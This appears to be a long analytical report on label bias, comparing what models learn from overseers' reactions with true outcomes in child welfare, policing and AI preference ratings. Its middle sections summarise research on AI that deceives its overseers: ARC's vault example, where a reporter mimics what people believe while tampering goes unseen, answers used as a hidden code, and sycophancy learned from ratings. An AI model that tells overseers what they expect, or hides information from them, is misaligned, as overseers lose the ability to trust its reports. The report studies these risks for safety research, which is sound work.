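
The health-care case is better evidence because the data include a measure of illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues reanalysed the data in which spending had understated the needs of Black patients, using a public version whose artificial values approximately preserve the original patterns. They trained two models, both to predict future costs. One used 150 features, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographic details. The smaller model selected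 more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients, however many places the care programme had.

In child welfare, juvenile probation records barely improved the Allegheny tool's accuracy at predicting removal, but even a large gain would not have settled whether to include them. The county would need to know whether children in families with probation records are harmed more often than children in otherwise similar families, or only removed more often. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample when it is too expensive to collect for everyone. Such a sample may be too small to train a model but large enough to compare two sets of features.

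### A model that predicts what people will believe

A developer can delete the neighbourhood from a spreadsheet, but it is much harder to stop a capable AI model from working out what its overseer can see and will believe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report written at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation, describes what might happen if developers train such a model on people's answers.

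"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions. People judge the forecast videos, and the system chooses actions that lead to videos they like. But one way to get a good video is to tamper with the camera. A predictor that correctly forecasts the faked video presumably has information about the tampering somewhere in its calculations.

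To extract this information, the developers add a *reporter*, a second part that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on people's answers about scenes simple enough for them to judge confidently. Two very different reporters would do well in this training. A *direct translator* translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. A *human simulator* gives the answer that a person watching the video would give.

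| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | No | Yes |

The training data contain only the first two kinds of scene, because people can't reliably label the third. If all the labels are correct, both reporters fit the data perfectly, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. But if people mislabel, say, 10 scenes out of 1,000, the translator's answers will differ from 10 of the labels and the simulator's will match them all, so training will favour the simulator.

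Greater capability could add to this pressure. A more capable model can predict people's mistakes more precisely, so copying them improves its score more. Its representation of the world may also become larger and less like ours. If the predictor represents a room as a collection of atoms, the translator needs a complicated rule to find the diamond among them, while simulating a person is no harder than before. Simulation might then be the simpler solution. With a small predictor, the translator could easily be simpler, because it needs to locate only a few concepts, whereas the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning to answer a single question.

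### Proposed remedies

Christiano and colleagues test each remedy by looking for a plausible situation in which it would fail. If they find one, they reject the remedy, even if the situation is unlikely.

| Remedy | Why it might work | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Take labels from a person who secretly planned the tampering | The planner knows things that a viewer would miss | The reporter simulates an ideally careful person, who would still miss tampering based on unknown physics |
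| Use AI assistants to improve people's understanding first | People can then label harder scenes | The predictor may learn some facts much more cheaply than people and assistants can |
| Penalise complicated reporters | A simulator must contain a model of a person | Translation from a very large predictor may be more complicated still |
| Penalise slow reporters | A translator can reuse the predictor's work | Simulating a person may be quick enough on the training scenes |
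| Penalise reliance on late steps in the predictor's calculation | The theft comes before the finished video | A thief may disable the camera first, which settles what people will believe before any theft |

They could not rule out that a cleverly designed set of training scenes might make direct translation the fastest way to answer.

ARC then offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals, 32 of which won. One group of winning proposals would reward the reporter for giving answers that help another AI system with a task. But Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains that a reporter could pass on useful information without answering truthfully, by using its answers to doubtful questions as a code. Another winning proposal would penalise answers that change abruptly when the world changes slightly. If a thief put a screen in front of the camera a little faster each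 time, a simulator would suddenly change its answer once the screen went up too quickly for anyone to notice. However, the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change that greatly alters the meaning. A translator's answers would then change abruptly too.

These counterexamples describe what training could produce, and nobody had observed them. They are good reasons not to treat any of the remedies as a guarantee, but they don't show how often a remedy would fail in practice.

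### How far the two arguments agree

The theorem and the simulator argument overlap when people make predictable mistakes. Suppose the training scenes include some faked videos, and people label those scenes "safe". Other things being equal, a faked video makes the label "safe" more likely and a safe diamond less likely. A model that can detect fakes will use that ability to predict the labels better and will become worse at predicting whether the diamond is safe. Detecting fakes plays the same role as knowing the neighbourhood did for the two people with arrest records.

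Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study a student model trained only on an imperfect supervisor's labels. In their simplest case, the student's squared error is the sum of the part of the truth that the student can't represent and the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent. Giving the student more capacity can reduce the first part and increase the second. Representing an additional direction of variation lowers the student's error if the truth varies more along it than the supervisor's error does. This is the condition in Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' theorem, written another way.

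In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in each of two situations, but the student's error is 3 in the first and 6 in the second. They prove that a developer may be unable to tell which situation they are in, even with unlimited unlabelled data, though a modest number of correct labels can be enough. Their mathematics covers linear learners, and ordinary language model training is not linear.

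The parallel is limited because the theorem applies to errors in the training labels, while the simulator argument can work even if every label is right. That argument concerns which of two equally accurate models training will find, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem's remedy is also of little use in the vault, because the reporter needs information about the video, and that same information is evidence about the diamond.

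Together, the two arguments show that predicting reactions perfectly doesn't guarantee predicting outcomes accurately. They don't show that more capable models generally become less truthful. Under the theorem, a model that gets better at predicting reactions can get better or worse at predicting outcomes, depending on the kind of mistakes people make. If those mistakes are random, a model that predicts people's answers better also has more information about the truth.

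### What language models do with flawed labels

Experiments suggest that language models filter out some of their teachers' mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the best-known result, in which researchers trained a GPT-4-level model using only the answers of a GPT-2-level model. The stronger model recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them, so it did more than imitate its teacher.

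Mistakes seem more likely to survive when they are regular. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model with no preference would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59.0%, though smaller models showed no preference. When one false rule produced all the errors of a given type, the models showed no preference for the truth at any of these sizes, except with one false rule of a different design. These models are tiny by current standards, but the pattern is what we would expect from the theorem.

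Other researchers try to avoid human labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a method for extracting yes-or-no answers from a model's internal activity without labels showing which answers are right. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used models that answered truthfully when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and untruthfully when it contained "Bob". Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity for Alice's easy questions could recover much of the truth about Bob's hard ones. This is encouraging because it resembles the step from scenes people can judge to scenes they can't.

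More recently, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a label-free method on a task at which pretrained models far outperform people. The method reached 80% accuracy, as high as training on correct labels, while people reached about 60%. It failed when the researchers defined a good poem as one that mentioned the sun, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem would suggest that definition. The method can elicit a concept the model already has, but developers can't use it to specify which concept they mean.

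Developers have also built something close to ARC's reporter. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle can reconstruct the text the other model was reading and use it to answer correctly. Anyone with the text could have given the same answer, so a correct answer need not reveal anything hidden. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) adds that oracles can develop blind spots for particular concepts after further training.

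A natural language autoencoder is trained without human answers. One model describes a pattern of activity in words, a second reconstructs the pattern from the description, and both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. This training does not directly reward the first model for descriptions that match what people expect to hear. But its descriptions include false claims about the text, and *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that these do not become rarer with training. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared such descriptions with an activation oracle's answers about the same activity and found that the two shared only a minority of their concepts.

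Another approach is to tell the model how flawed its evaluator is. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) had a model judge users' answers to one-digit additions. They rewarded it by varying amounts for agreeing with wrong answers, and included a label in each prompt describing how easily the evaluator was swayed. They then tested the model with a new label, for an evaluator who could not be swayed. The rate of false agreement was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. The result varied widely, and three of the nine training runs failed to overcome the model's existing tendency to agree. The model could surely do the sums, so the experiment tested whether it would report correct answers it could already work out. It also depended on the researchers being able to describe the evaluator's weakness.

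### Limiting what the model can learn from

If a model can copy only the biases its features reveal, a developer can choose features that reveal less. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, tested this on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They treated the admissions officers' scores, from 4 to 20, as the truth. To create biased labels, they raised men's scores and lowered women's by an average of up to 2.5 points.

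Their first model used text embeddings, long lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a document. A classifier could use these embeddings to tell men from women almost perfectly, even though the researchers had left out explicit records of gender. Isley and colleagues show that such a model should pass on about 91% of the added gap between men and women. At the largest bias, almost no women remained in the top fifth of applicants. Removing names, pronouns and similar clues from the documents was not enough, because a classifier given a random man and woman could still tell which was which 81% of the time.

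They replaced the embeddings with a rubric of 396 measures that admissions staff considered important, such as grades and work experience, and had a language model score each application on them. Models using the rubric showed almost no gender bias in tests that changed only an applicant's apparent gender. They predicted the biased labels less accurately than the embedding models did, but the original scores more accurately, as the theorem allows.

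The test favoured the rubric, since the "true" scores came from the same admissions process that had shaped it. The rubric also protects less well against a bias towards something it records. In another simulation, the researchers rewarded applicants for studying economics, business or engineering, subjects in which most students were men. Models using the rubric still showed no gender bias when only an applicant's apparent gender changed, and they admitted more balanced classes than the embedding models. But because the rubric recorded applicants' subjects, the models learned to favour the rewarded ones, and the quality of the admitted class fell as the reward grew.

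Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, apply the same idea to reward models and explicitly treat raters' biases as label bias. They started from the constitution Anthropic publishes for its AI model Claude, a long statement of how the model should behave. An AI model turned it into 329 criteria, and the experiments used 89 of them. The reward for an answer is a weighted sum of its scores on these criteria. The weights were fitted to rankings of answers made by AI models following the constitution, not by human raters.

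To test whether reward models copy bias from the preferences they are fitted to, Gaebler and colleagues asked models to recommend one of two jobs to a person. Women held at least 90% of the positions in one occupation and at most 10% in the other, and the researchers varied the person's name and pronouns. They reversed a growing share of the original answer preferences that went against gender stereotypes, until every preference favoured the stereotype. They fitted rubric-based rewards and five ordinary, "black-box" reward models to these preferences. For each reward model, they then trained a language model on the answers it chose.

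With black-box rewards, the share of stereotyped recommendations rose substantially as the labels became more biased. The trained models also recommended more stereotyped films, although the biased labels covered only jobs. With rubric-based rewards, the share changed little, even when every job preference in the data followed the stereotype. Results were similar for all three language models.

The rubric includes a criterion for whether an answer would differ if the person's demographic details were missing, but no criterion records which group the difference favours. A reward built from the rubric can therefore penalise unequal treatment but can't directly favour a stereotype. Some of the difference between the rubric and the black-box models may also come from the training data. The researchers fitted the rubric's weights to the altered job preferences and a larger number of unaltered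 rankings on other subjects, but adapted the black-box models on the altered job preferences alone.

The rubric also let the researchers see that, for one of the three models, the fitted reward gave a positive weight to sycophancy, which the constitution discourages. They replaced that weight with a penalty. The trained model's ratings of a piece of writing then depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it, even for a type of writing absent from training. Comparisons alone can't isolate sycophancy, so the grader checked each answer against the model's answer to the same prompt without the user's opinion.

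Gaebler and colleagues trained their models on answers chosen from a fixed set, so they did not test what happens when a model can search for new ways to earn a high score. Behaviour that the rubric leaves out can still influence training through the criteria the rubric includes. The scores also depend on what the grader can detect. In ARC's vault example, a criterion for whether the diamond is safe would not help if the grader believed the faked video.

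## How far reactions and outcomes differ in the data

The damage from label bias depends on its size and on whether it is random. Suppose raters prefer the better of two answers 70% of the time but click the wrong button in 20% of cases. The better answer then wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of comparisons. That is still a majority, so a reward model with enough data will rank the two answers correctly. Errors that affect some kinds of cases more than others can reverse the ranking, as they did for groups A and B.

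To find out which kind of error a set of labels contains, researchers need evidence about the outcome from a source other than the overseer. Doctors' records provide some of this evidence for child welfare, as do surveys of victims and offenders for crime. Ratings usually have no outside record to compare against, except where someone can check an answer's facts.

### Allegheny's scores and hospital injuries

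Most children in Allegheny County use UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, whether or not their families rely on public services. Its records therefore over-represent poor families much less than the county's own databases do. The developers of the Allegheny tool linked the hospital's records to the county's referrals to see whether children with high scores had more injuries.

*Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2020) covers 47,305 children referred between 2010 and 2016. It compares the children in the highest 5% of scores with those in the lowest half.

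| Children with a hospital visit, per 100 | Highest 5% of scores | Lowest 50% of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Injury from any cause | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Injury from abuse | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.0 | 0.1 |

They also used cancer visits as a placebo test and found no link between those visits and the scores. Abuse doesn't cause cancer, so a link would have suggested that high-scoring children just turn up in this hospital's records more often.

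These results are evidence against the claim that a removal score reflects only the county's behavior. The model had learned to predict removals, yet children in its highest-scoring group were three times as likely to have an injury visit as those in the lowest, and ten times as likely to have one for abuse. But this comparison leaves out the 45% of children in between, where a screener is most likely to need help. Even in the highest-scoring group, 98 of every 100 children had no recorded injury from abuse.

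The developers' 2019 report on the second version of the tool used a less extreme comparison. Vaithianathan and colleagues compared hospital visits after referrals that met the county's high-risk rule (a score of at least 18, with a child aged 16 or under) with visits after all other referrals. They reported the results as odds ratios, which divide one group's odds by another's. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 10% of the other children had an injury visit, an odds ratio of 1.73 would mean that about 16% of the high-risk children had one.

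| Odds ratio, high-risk against all others (95% interval) | Any injury | Injury from abuse | Suicide | Cancer (placebo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All children | 1.73 (1.67–1.80) | 1.46 (1.34–1.59) | 1.71 (1.48–1.97) | 1.23 (0.95–1.61) |
| Black children | 1.41 (1.35–1.48) | 1.23 (1.10–1.37) | 1.30 (1.05–1.60) | 0.90 (0.61–1.32) |
| Non-Black children | 1.89 (1.79–2.00) | 1.60 (1.41–1.83) | 2.23 (1.83–2.72) | 1.68 (1.16–2.43) |

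The intervals may be too narrow because records of the same child are not independent. The analysis covers 82,211 records, each for one child on one referral, but only 46,507 children.

A high score is a weaker sign of later injury for a Black child than for a non-Black child. The tool is also slightly worse at predicting removal for Black children, ranking a random pair correctly 74% of the time, compared with 77% for non-Black children. Label bias could explain the weaker link with injury. If courts remove more Black children who are not in danger, the model will give high scores to more Black children who are safe, and a smaller share of high-scoring Black children will later be injured. However, the ACLU audit found that the household rule also classifies a larger share of Black households as high risk, which would bring more lower-risk children into the high-risk group even if the training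 labels were perfect.

Each odds ratio compares children only with others of their own group, so the ratios can't show whether the same score means the same danger for both groups. If 10% of the lower-scoring children in each group had an injury visit, then about 17% of high-risk non-Black children and 14% of high-risk Black children would have had one, and the label "high risk" would overstate the danger to Black children. If the rate was instead 13% for lower-scoring Black children and still 10% for lower-scoring non-Black children, the two high-risk groups would have the same injury rate.

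### What the cancer result implies

Vaithianathan and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the overall cancer figure than the table supports, namely that the tool identifies only children at risk of abuse-related injuries. The overall interval runs up to 1.61, so it is compatible with a sizeable association. The overall figure also averages two groups that look different. For non-Black children, the odds ratio for cancer is 1.68, with an interval that excludes 1, and is higher than their odds ratio for abuse-related injuries.

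Something other than maltreatment therefore seems to link high scores to hospital visits among non-Black children. Perhaps lower-scoring non-Black families more often use other hospitals or move away. The researchers matched county and hospital records probabilistically, so families with long county files may also have been easier to find in the hospital's data.

Dividing each odds ratio by the one for cancer gives a crude correction. For non-Black children, this lowers the figure for any injury from 1.89 to about 1.13 and the figure for abuse from 1.60 to about 0.95. For Black children, it raises the figures to about 1.57 and 1.37, which reverses the racial difference. The calculation is too rough to rely on, because cancer is rare and the interval for non-Black children would allow a corrected injury figure anywhere from 0.78 to 1.63. Also, whatever raises cancer visits may not raise injury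 visits by the same proportion. But the placebo result does make the non-Black figures weaker evidence than they appear, and the racial difference in the table shouldn't be taken at face value.

In a similar study in San Diego County, Putnam-Hornstein, Prindle and colleagues (2021) linked hospital records to scores from a California model that predicts future child welfare involvement. Their report, *Using Hospital Data to Predict Child Maltreatment Risk*, describes a strong association between the scores and maltreatment-related injuries, but none with visits unrelated to maltreatment, which are a broader placebo outcome than cancer.

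Vaithianathan, Rouland and Putnam-Hornstein, in *Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment* (2018), compared risk scores with deaths as well as injuries. They trained a model to predict substantiated maltreatment using children born in New Zealand in 2010, then applied it to those born in 2011. The 10% of children with the highest scores were 4.8 times as likely as the rest to die after the first month of infancy, and twice as likely to go to hospital with an injury. For the highest 20%, the figures were 4.2 and 1.8. Deaths are recorded whether or not anyone suspects abuse. The high-scoring children were in more danger, but illness and poverty also raise infant mortality, so maltreatment may not have been the reason.

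The agencies did not produce the hospital and death records used in these studies. The researchers were less independent, because Vaithianathan or Putnam-Hornstein worked on each study, and both had helped build the Allegheny tool.

### Harm that hospitals do not record

In hospital data, a diagnosis of abuse is a specific record of injury, but it is also a reaction, because a doctor has to suspect abuse and write it down. A study of US hospital admissions, led by Fereshteh Salimi-Jazi of Stanford according to MDedge, found that doctors suspected abuse more often in Black children. HealthDay's *Black Children Suspected of Experiencing Child Abuse at Higher Rates* gives an odds ratio of 1.10 after adjustment for socioeconomic factors and hospital characteristics. This difference is small, but abuse diagnoses could share some of the bias they are supposed to check.

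Counting every injury avoids this problem but includes many accidents. Lee, Gonzalez-Izquierdo and Gilbert (2012), in *Risk of Maltreatment-Related Injury*, examined 260,294 admissions of children under five to English hospitals with a fracture or a head or neck injury. Hospitals coded only 3.2% of these admissions as related to maltreatment. The true share is probably higher, since doctors miss some abuse, but most of the injuries were presumably accidents.

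Neither kind of record covers neglect well. In *Prevalence of Injuries Among Medicaid Enrolled Infants Prior to Child Abuse*, 70% of the children had no documented injury before a doctor diagnosed maltreatment. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* (2026) reports that models that use only insurance claims identify abuse and neglect with low to moderate accuracy.

This is a serious limitation because most of a child welfare agency's work involves neglect. In *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023), 88% of the Michigan hotline calls studied included an allegation of neglect and 24% included an allegation of physical abuse. Neglect cases are also where a caseworker can most easily mistake poverty for bad parenting, which was Eubanks's main worry. The hospital checks are therefore strongest for the kind of harm where the label was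 least in doubt.

### Removals at equal risk in Michigan

Baron and colleagues tried to measure directly how far removal decisions depart from actual danger, by asking whether Black and white children with the same risk at home are equally likely to enter foster care. This is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened at home to a child who was removed.

They got around this by using the way Michigan assigns staff. Each hotline call goes to the screener who has waited longest, so the calls that different screeners receive are alike on average. Some screeners' calls almost never lead to a removal, so what happens to the children on those calls is a good estimate of what would happen to all children if they stayed at home. The researchers extended the trend across screeners to an imaginary screener whose calls never led to a removal. They did the same for investigators,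 whom local offices assign in rotation. The data cover 206,570 calls and, in a separate sample, 244,576 investigations.

| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of a new investigation within six months if left at home | 12.9% | 14.1% |
| Calls that led to removal | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| Removal rate among those who would have had a new investigation | 8.5% | 4.5% |

The first two rows have the same pattern as the invented example of groups A and B. By this measure, white children were at slightly higher risk, but Black children were more likely to be removed. If a model trained on these removals could infer race from other records, it might learn to rank the groups in the wrong order.

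At equal risk, a call about a Black child was 1.1 percentage points more likely to end in removal, the 55% difference that Rittenhouse and colleagues cite. Screeners accounted for 13% to 19% of the difference and investigators for the rest. The third row's estimate of *s*, the chance of a reaction when the outcome is present, is nearly twice as high for Black children. The difference in *f*, the chance of an unwarranted removal, was small and not statistically significant.

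Baron and colleagues suggest that agencies may leave too many white children in dangerous homes, whereas critics usually worry that agencies take Black children from safe ones. The evidence doesn't rule out unwarranted removals, though. Only about 14% of the children would have had a new investigation, so the four-point difference among them contributes about 0.6 points to the overall gap of 1.1. The rest comes from a difference of roughly 0.6 points among the much larger number of children at low risk, and that difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

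The study measures maltreatment using agency records of new investigations, which require someone to report the family again and a screener to accept the report. Baron and colleagues acknowledge that this probably biases their estimate. If people report Black families too readily, some of the Black children counted as at risk are actually safe, and the true gap in removals between children in equal danger is larger than estimated. Such over-reporting would not weaken the evidence that a gap exists, but it would make it less clear which risk group the gap lies in, because some removals of Black children counted as high-risk may have been unwarranted.

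A national version of the study, *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement* (2024), replaces the extrapolation with bounds. It calculates the gap under two assumptions: that every removed child would have suffered further harm at home, and that removed children faced only the same risk as those who stayed. Because only 6.2% of investigated children enter foster care, the two assumptions give similar answers. The gap was again larger among children at risk, by a factor of more than five, and it shrank between 2008 and 2020. The researchers also tried substantiated investigations and later removals as measures of maltreatment, but both still come from agency records.

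The data on race also come partly from the agency. *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*, by the same team, found that Michigan's investigators had misrecorded the race of 8% to 9% of Black and white children, which hid about 24% of the gap.

Baron and colleagues also mention that supervisors and judges in Michigan rarely disagree with an investigator who recommends removal. Allegheny County defends using removal as a label partly by pointing out that a judge makes the decision. If its judges also rarely disagree with investigators, the label is closer to the agency's own opinion than the county suggests.

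### Arrests for violent crime in 16 states

Skeem and Lowenkamp defended arrest for violence as the least biased label because police have little choice about making such arrests. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* tests that idea with about 3.5 million violent incidents that police forces in 16 states reported to the FBI from 2007 to 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or White.

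| Share of offences that led to an arrest | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

For these offences, police were more likely to arrest White offenders than Black offenders. A score trained on such arrests would tend to underestimate the risk from Black offenders, whereas the usual worry is that policing leads scores to overestimate it.

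Much of the difference in arrest rates between Black and White offenders comes from where the offences took place. In Memphis, where 89% of simple assault offenders were Black, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest. In and around Nashville, where 57% were Black, 54% did. Within each city, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis had about half of Tennessee's assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by White offenders, so the statewide arrest rate was 20 percentage points lower for Black offenders. Detroit had a similar effect on Michigan's figures.

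Police forces generally made arrests less often where a larger share of offenders were Black. The paper suggests that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, and that people who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Differences in how forces record crimes could also contribute.

For an individual risk score, location is a bigger problem than the racial averages. If each assault has an independent chance of arrest, someone who commits three assaults in Memphis has about a 60% chance of at least one arrest, while someone who commits two in Nashville has a 79% chance. A score trained on arrests in both cities would tend to rank the less violent person as the greater risk. Arrest rates also vary by offence. Police make arrests in about a quarter of recorded rapes and more than half of aggravated assaults, so a score that predicts arrest for any violent offence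 will tend to underestimate the danger from sex offenders.

The defenders were therefore right that these data show no general tendency to arrest Black offenders more readily for violence, but wrong if they meant that violent arrests measure violence evenly. Statistical adjustments meant to isolate the effect of race gave unstable results, and the direction of the effect sometimes depended on the victim's race, so the paper draws no conclusion about discrimination by individual officers.

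All of this evidence comes from the police and covers the step from a recorded offence to an arrest, so crimes that nobody reported are missing. Some forces may not file incidents that ended without an arrest, which would exaggerate the differences between places. The data also have no offender identifiers, so they can't show who offended again.

### Simulating the offences that police missed

*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* uses surveys to estimate what the police did not record. It starts with 10,000 people from the arrest records of Harris County, Texas, and calculates four risk scores for each: the Public Safety Assessment's scores for a new arrest and a new violent arrest, a pretrial score from Virginia, and a reconviction score called OGRS3. It then compares Black and White people of the same sex who have similar ages and arrest records.

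The researchers next estimated how often each kind of offence leads to an arrest. For drug offences and drunk driving, they used a national survey in which people report their own behaviour, and for violent, sexual and property crimes, they used the national survey of victims. They divided each group's arrests by these rates to estimate its total offences. They then distributed the offences that had not led to an arrest at random within each group, giving more to people with more arrests, and compared people with similar simulated histories.

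| Black–White gap, as a percentage of the score's range | Similar arrests | Similar simulated offences |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| OGRS3 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia pretrial score | 2.8 | 10.7 |

Black people scored higher than White people with similar simulated offences. On the Public Safety Assessment's scale of 1 to 6, the gap in scores for a new arrest grew from about 0.06 points to 0.36. That average gap is modest, but it is enough to move some people into a higher category. The researchers found no similar increase for Hispanic people, for whom they had poorer survey data.

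This result is in the opposite direction from the one for violent arrests in the 16 states, probably largely because the crimes are different. The survey data show that Black men are more likely than White men to be arrested for drug offences and drunk driving. These offences are common and rarely lead to arrest, so they add a great deal to the simulated histories. The researchers suggest that these offences also explain why the gap is larger in the score for any new arrest than in the score for violent arrests. A developer therefore can't assume that bias in arrests always runs in the same direction.

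The surveys are independent of the police, but the simulated histories depend on several assumptions. The arrest rates are national, and Harris County's may differ. The figures in the table also assign all the estimated offences to people with an arrest record, although some offenders have never been arrested. Assigning them only an estimated share made the gaps slightly smaller, and other changes to the assumptions made little difference to the Black–White results. The main limitation is that the simulation doesn't test who will offend again. It compares scores with past offences, and shows that two people with similar pasts may receive different scores because one was arrested more often.

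In *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024) reviewed research on racial differences in arrest as a measure of crime. They describe this research as extensive, but found that little of it had tried to measure how much bias those differences produce in risk scores. Most tests of the scores treat arrest as an unbiased measure of offending, so they can't detect this bias.

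### Raters who disagree with themselves

To see how consistent individual raters are, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had scored nearly identical material more than once. In PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with chatbots, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 pairs, or 20%. In 44 of those 136 pairs, the prompt and the answer were exactly the same. One rater scored a chatbot's standard reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

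Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 cases to raters who had no real preference and 14 to preferences formed on the spot. They selected these cases because the scores differed, so the breakdown doesn't show how common each problem is among ratings in general.

The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. Raters scored two differently worded versions of the same prompt within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. This part of the study used only seven pairs of prompts and 100 raters.

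Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such inconsistency isn't random noise that a large dataset would average out, because the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a company could not easily screen for it when hiring raters.

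Some of this pattern may come from the scale itself, because a rater who scores nearly everything between 90 and 100 can't be very inconsistent and will also have a high average. The study shows that the choice of raters affects the labels. It doesn't show that the consistent raters were right or that the changed verdicts were better, because it has no outside measure of how harmful the prompts were.

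Errors that raters share are harder to detect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to distressing material might change what raters prefer. If many raters worked under the same conditions, their preferences could shift in the same direction. Collecting more ratings would then not remove the bias, and checking whether raters agree would not reveal it. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but reports no measurement of the effect.

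### Does human feedback reward agreement?

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used three public datasets to test the common explanation that sycophancy comes from raters who like answers that agree with them. HH-RLHF contains choices by paid workers, Chatbot Arena contains votes by users of a public website, and Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries. An AI grader judged how strongly each answer endorsed what the user had said, and whether the user's claim was valid.

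| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 18,060 | 12,759 | 32,891 |
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both answers were equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap between more and less agreeable | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap for valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
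| Gap for contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Gap for invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

With ties left out, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 59% corresponds to a lead of about 0.4 points of reward.

Some of that lead is deserved, because agreeing with a user who is right is part of a good answer. In all three datasets, the gap is larger for valid factual claims than it is overall. Judging the claims independently helps to show how much of the apparent bonus for agreement is a reward for accuracy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the evidence weakens the simple explanation that raters generally prefer flattery.

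That conclusion fits Community Alignment best. In Chatbot Arena, the largest gap in the table is for invalid moral claims, where the user needed correcting. As the stakes rose from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Raters' bias towards agreement seems to depend on who they are, what task they are given and which conversations they see. A developer who measures it in one dataset can't assume the same figure for another.

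If users in the training data are usually right, agreeing with them is usually warranted, but a reward model may learn to score agreement itself highly, even when a user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking the balance of valid and invalid claims before training.

The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 275 of 299 test items, or 92%, and two other AI graders found overall gaps in the same direction. However, the human judges helped write the paper. AI graders have also probably learned partly from human ratings, so their ratings may reflect some of the preferences they are meant to detect.

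### What each check can see

| | Child welfare | Criminal justice | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence from outside the overseer | Hospital and death records | Surveys of victims and of offenders | Judgements of whether a claim is valid |
| Can it test individual cases? | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Best coverage | Serious physical injury | Crimes with a victim, drug use and drunk driving | Factual questions |
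| Main blind spot | Neglect | Which people reoffended without being caught | Questions of taste and contested values |

Child welfare has the best check on individual predictions, because researchers can link a particular child's score to that child's hospital records. Hospital records can also show whether using a score makes children safer, as in Grimon and Mills's randomised trial. But a score could do well on both tests and still be high for families that are poor but not neglectful. Testing for that would require people outside the agency to assess a sample of families, including some whose referrals the agency had screened out.

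Crime surveys include offences that the police never heard about, but they give only group averages. A few studies have followed individuals and asked them what offences they had committed. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* mentions one that followed young people in Philadelphia and Maricopa County, Arizona. Such data could test a risk score person by person, although the results might not apply to older people or other places.

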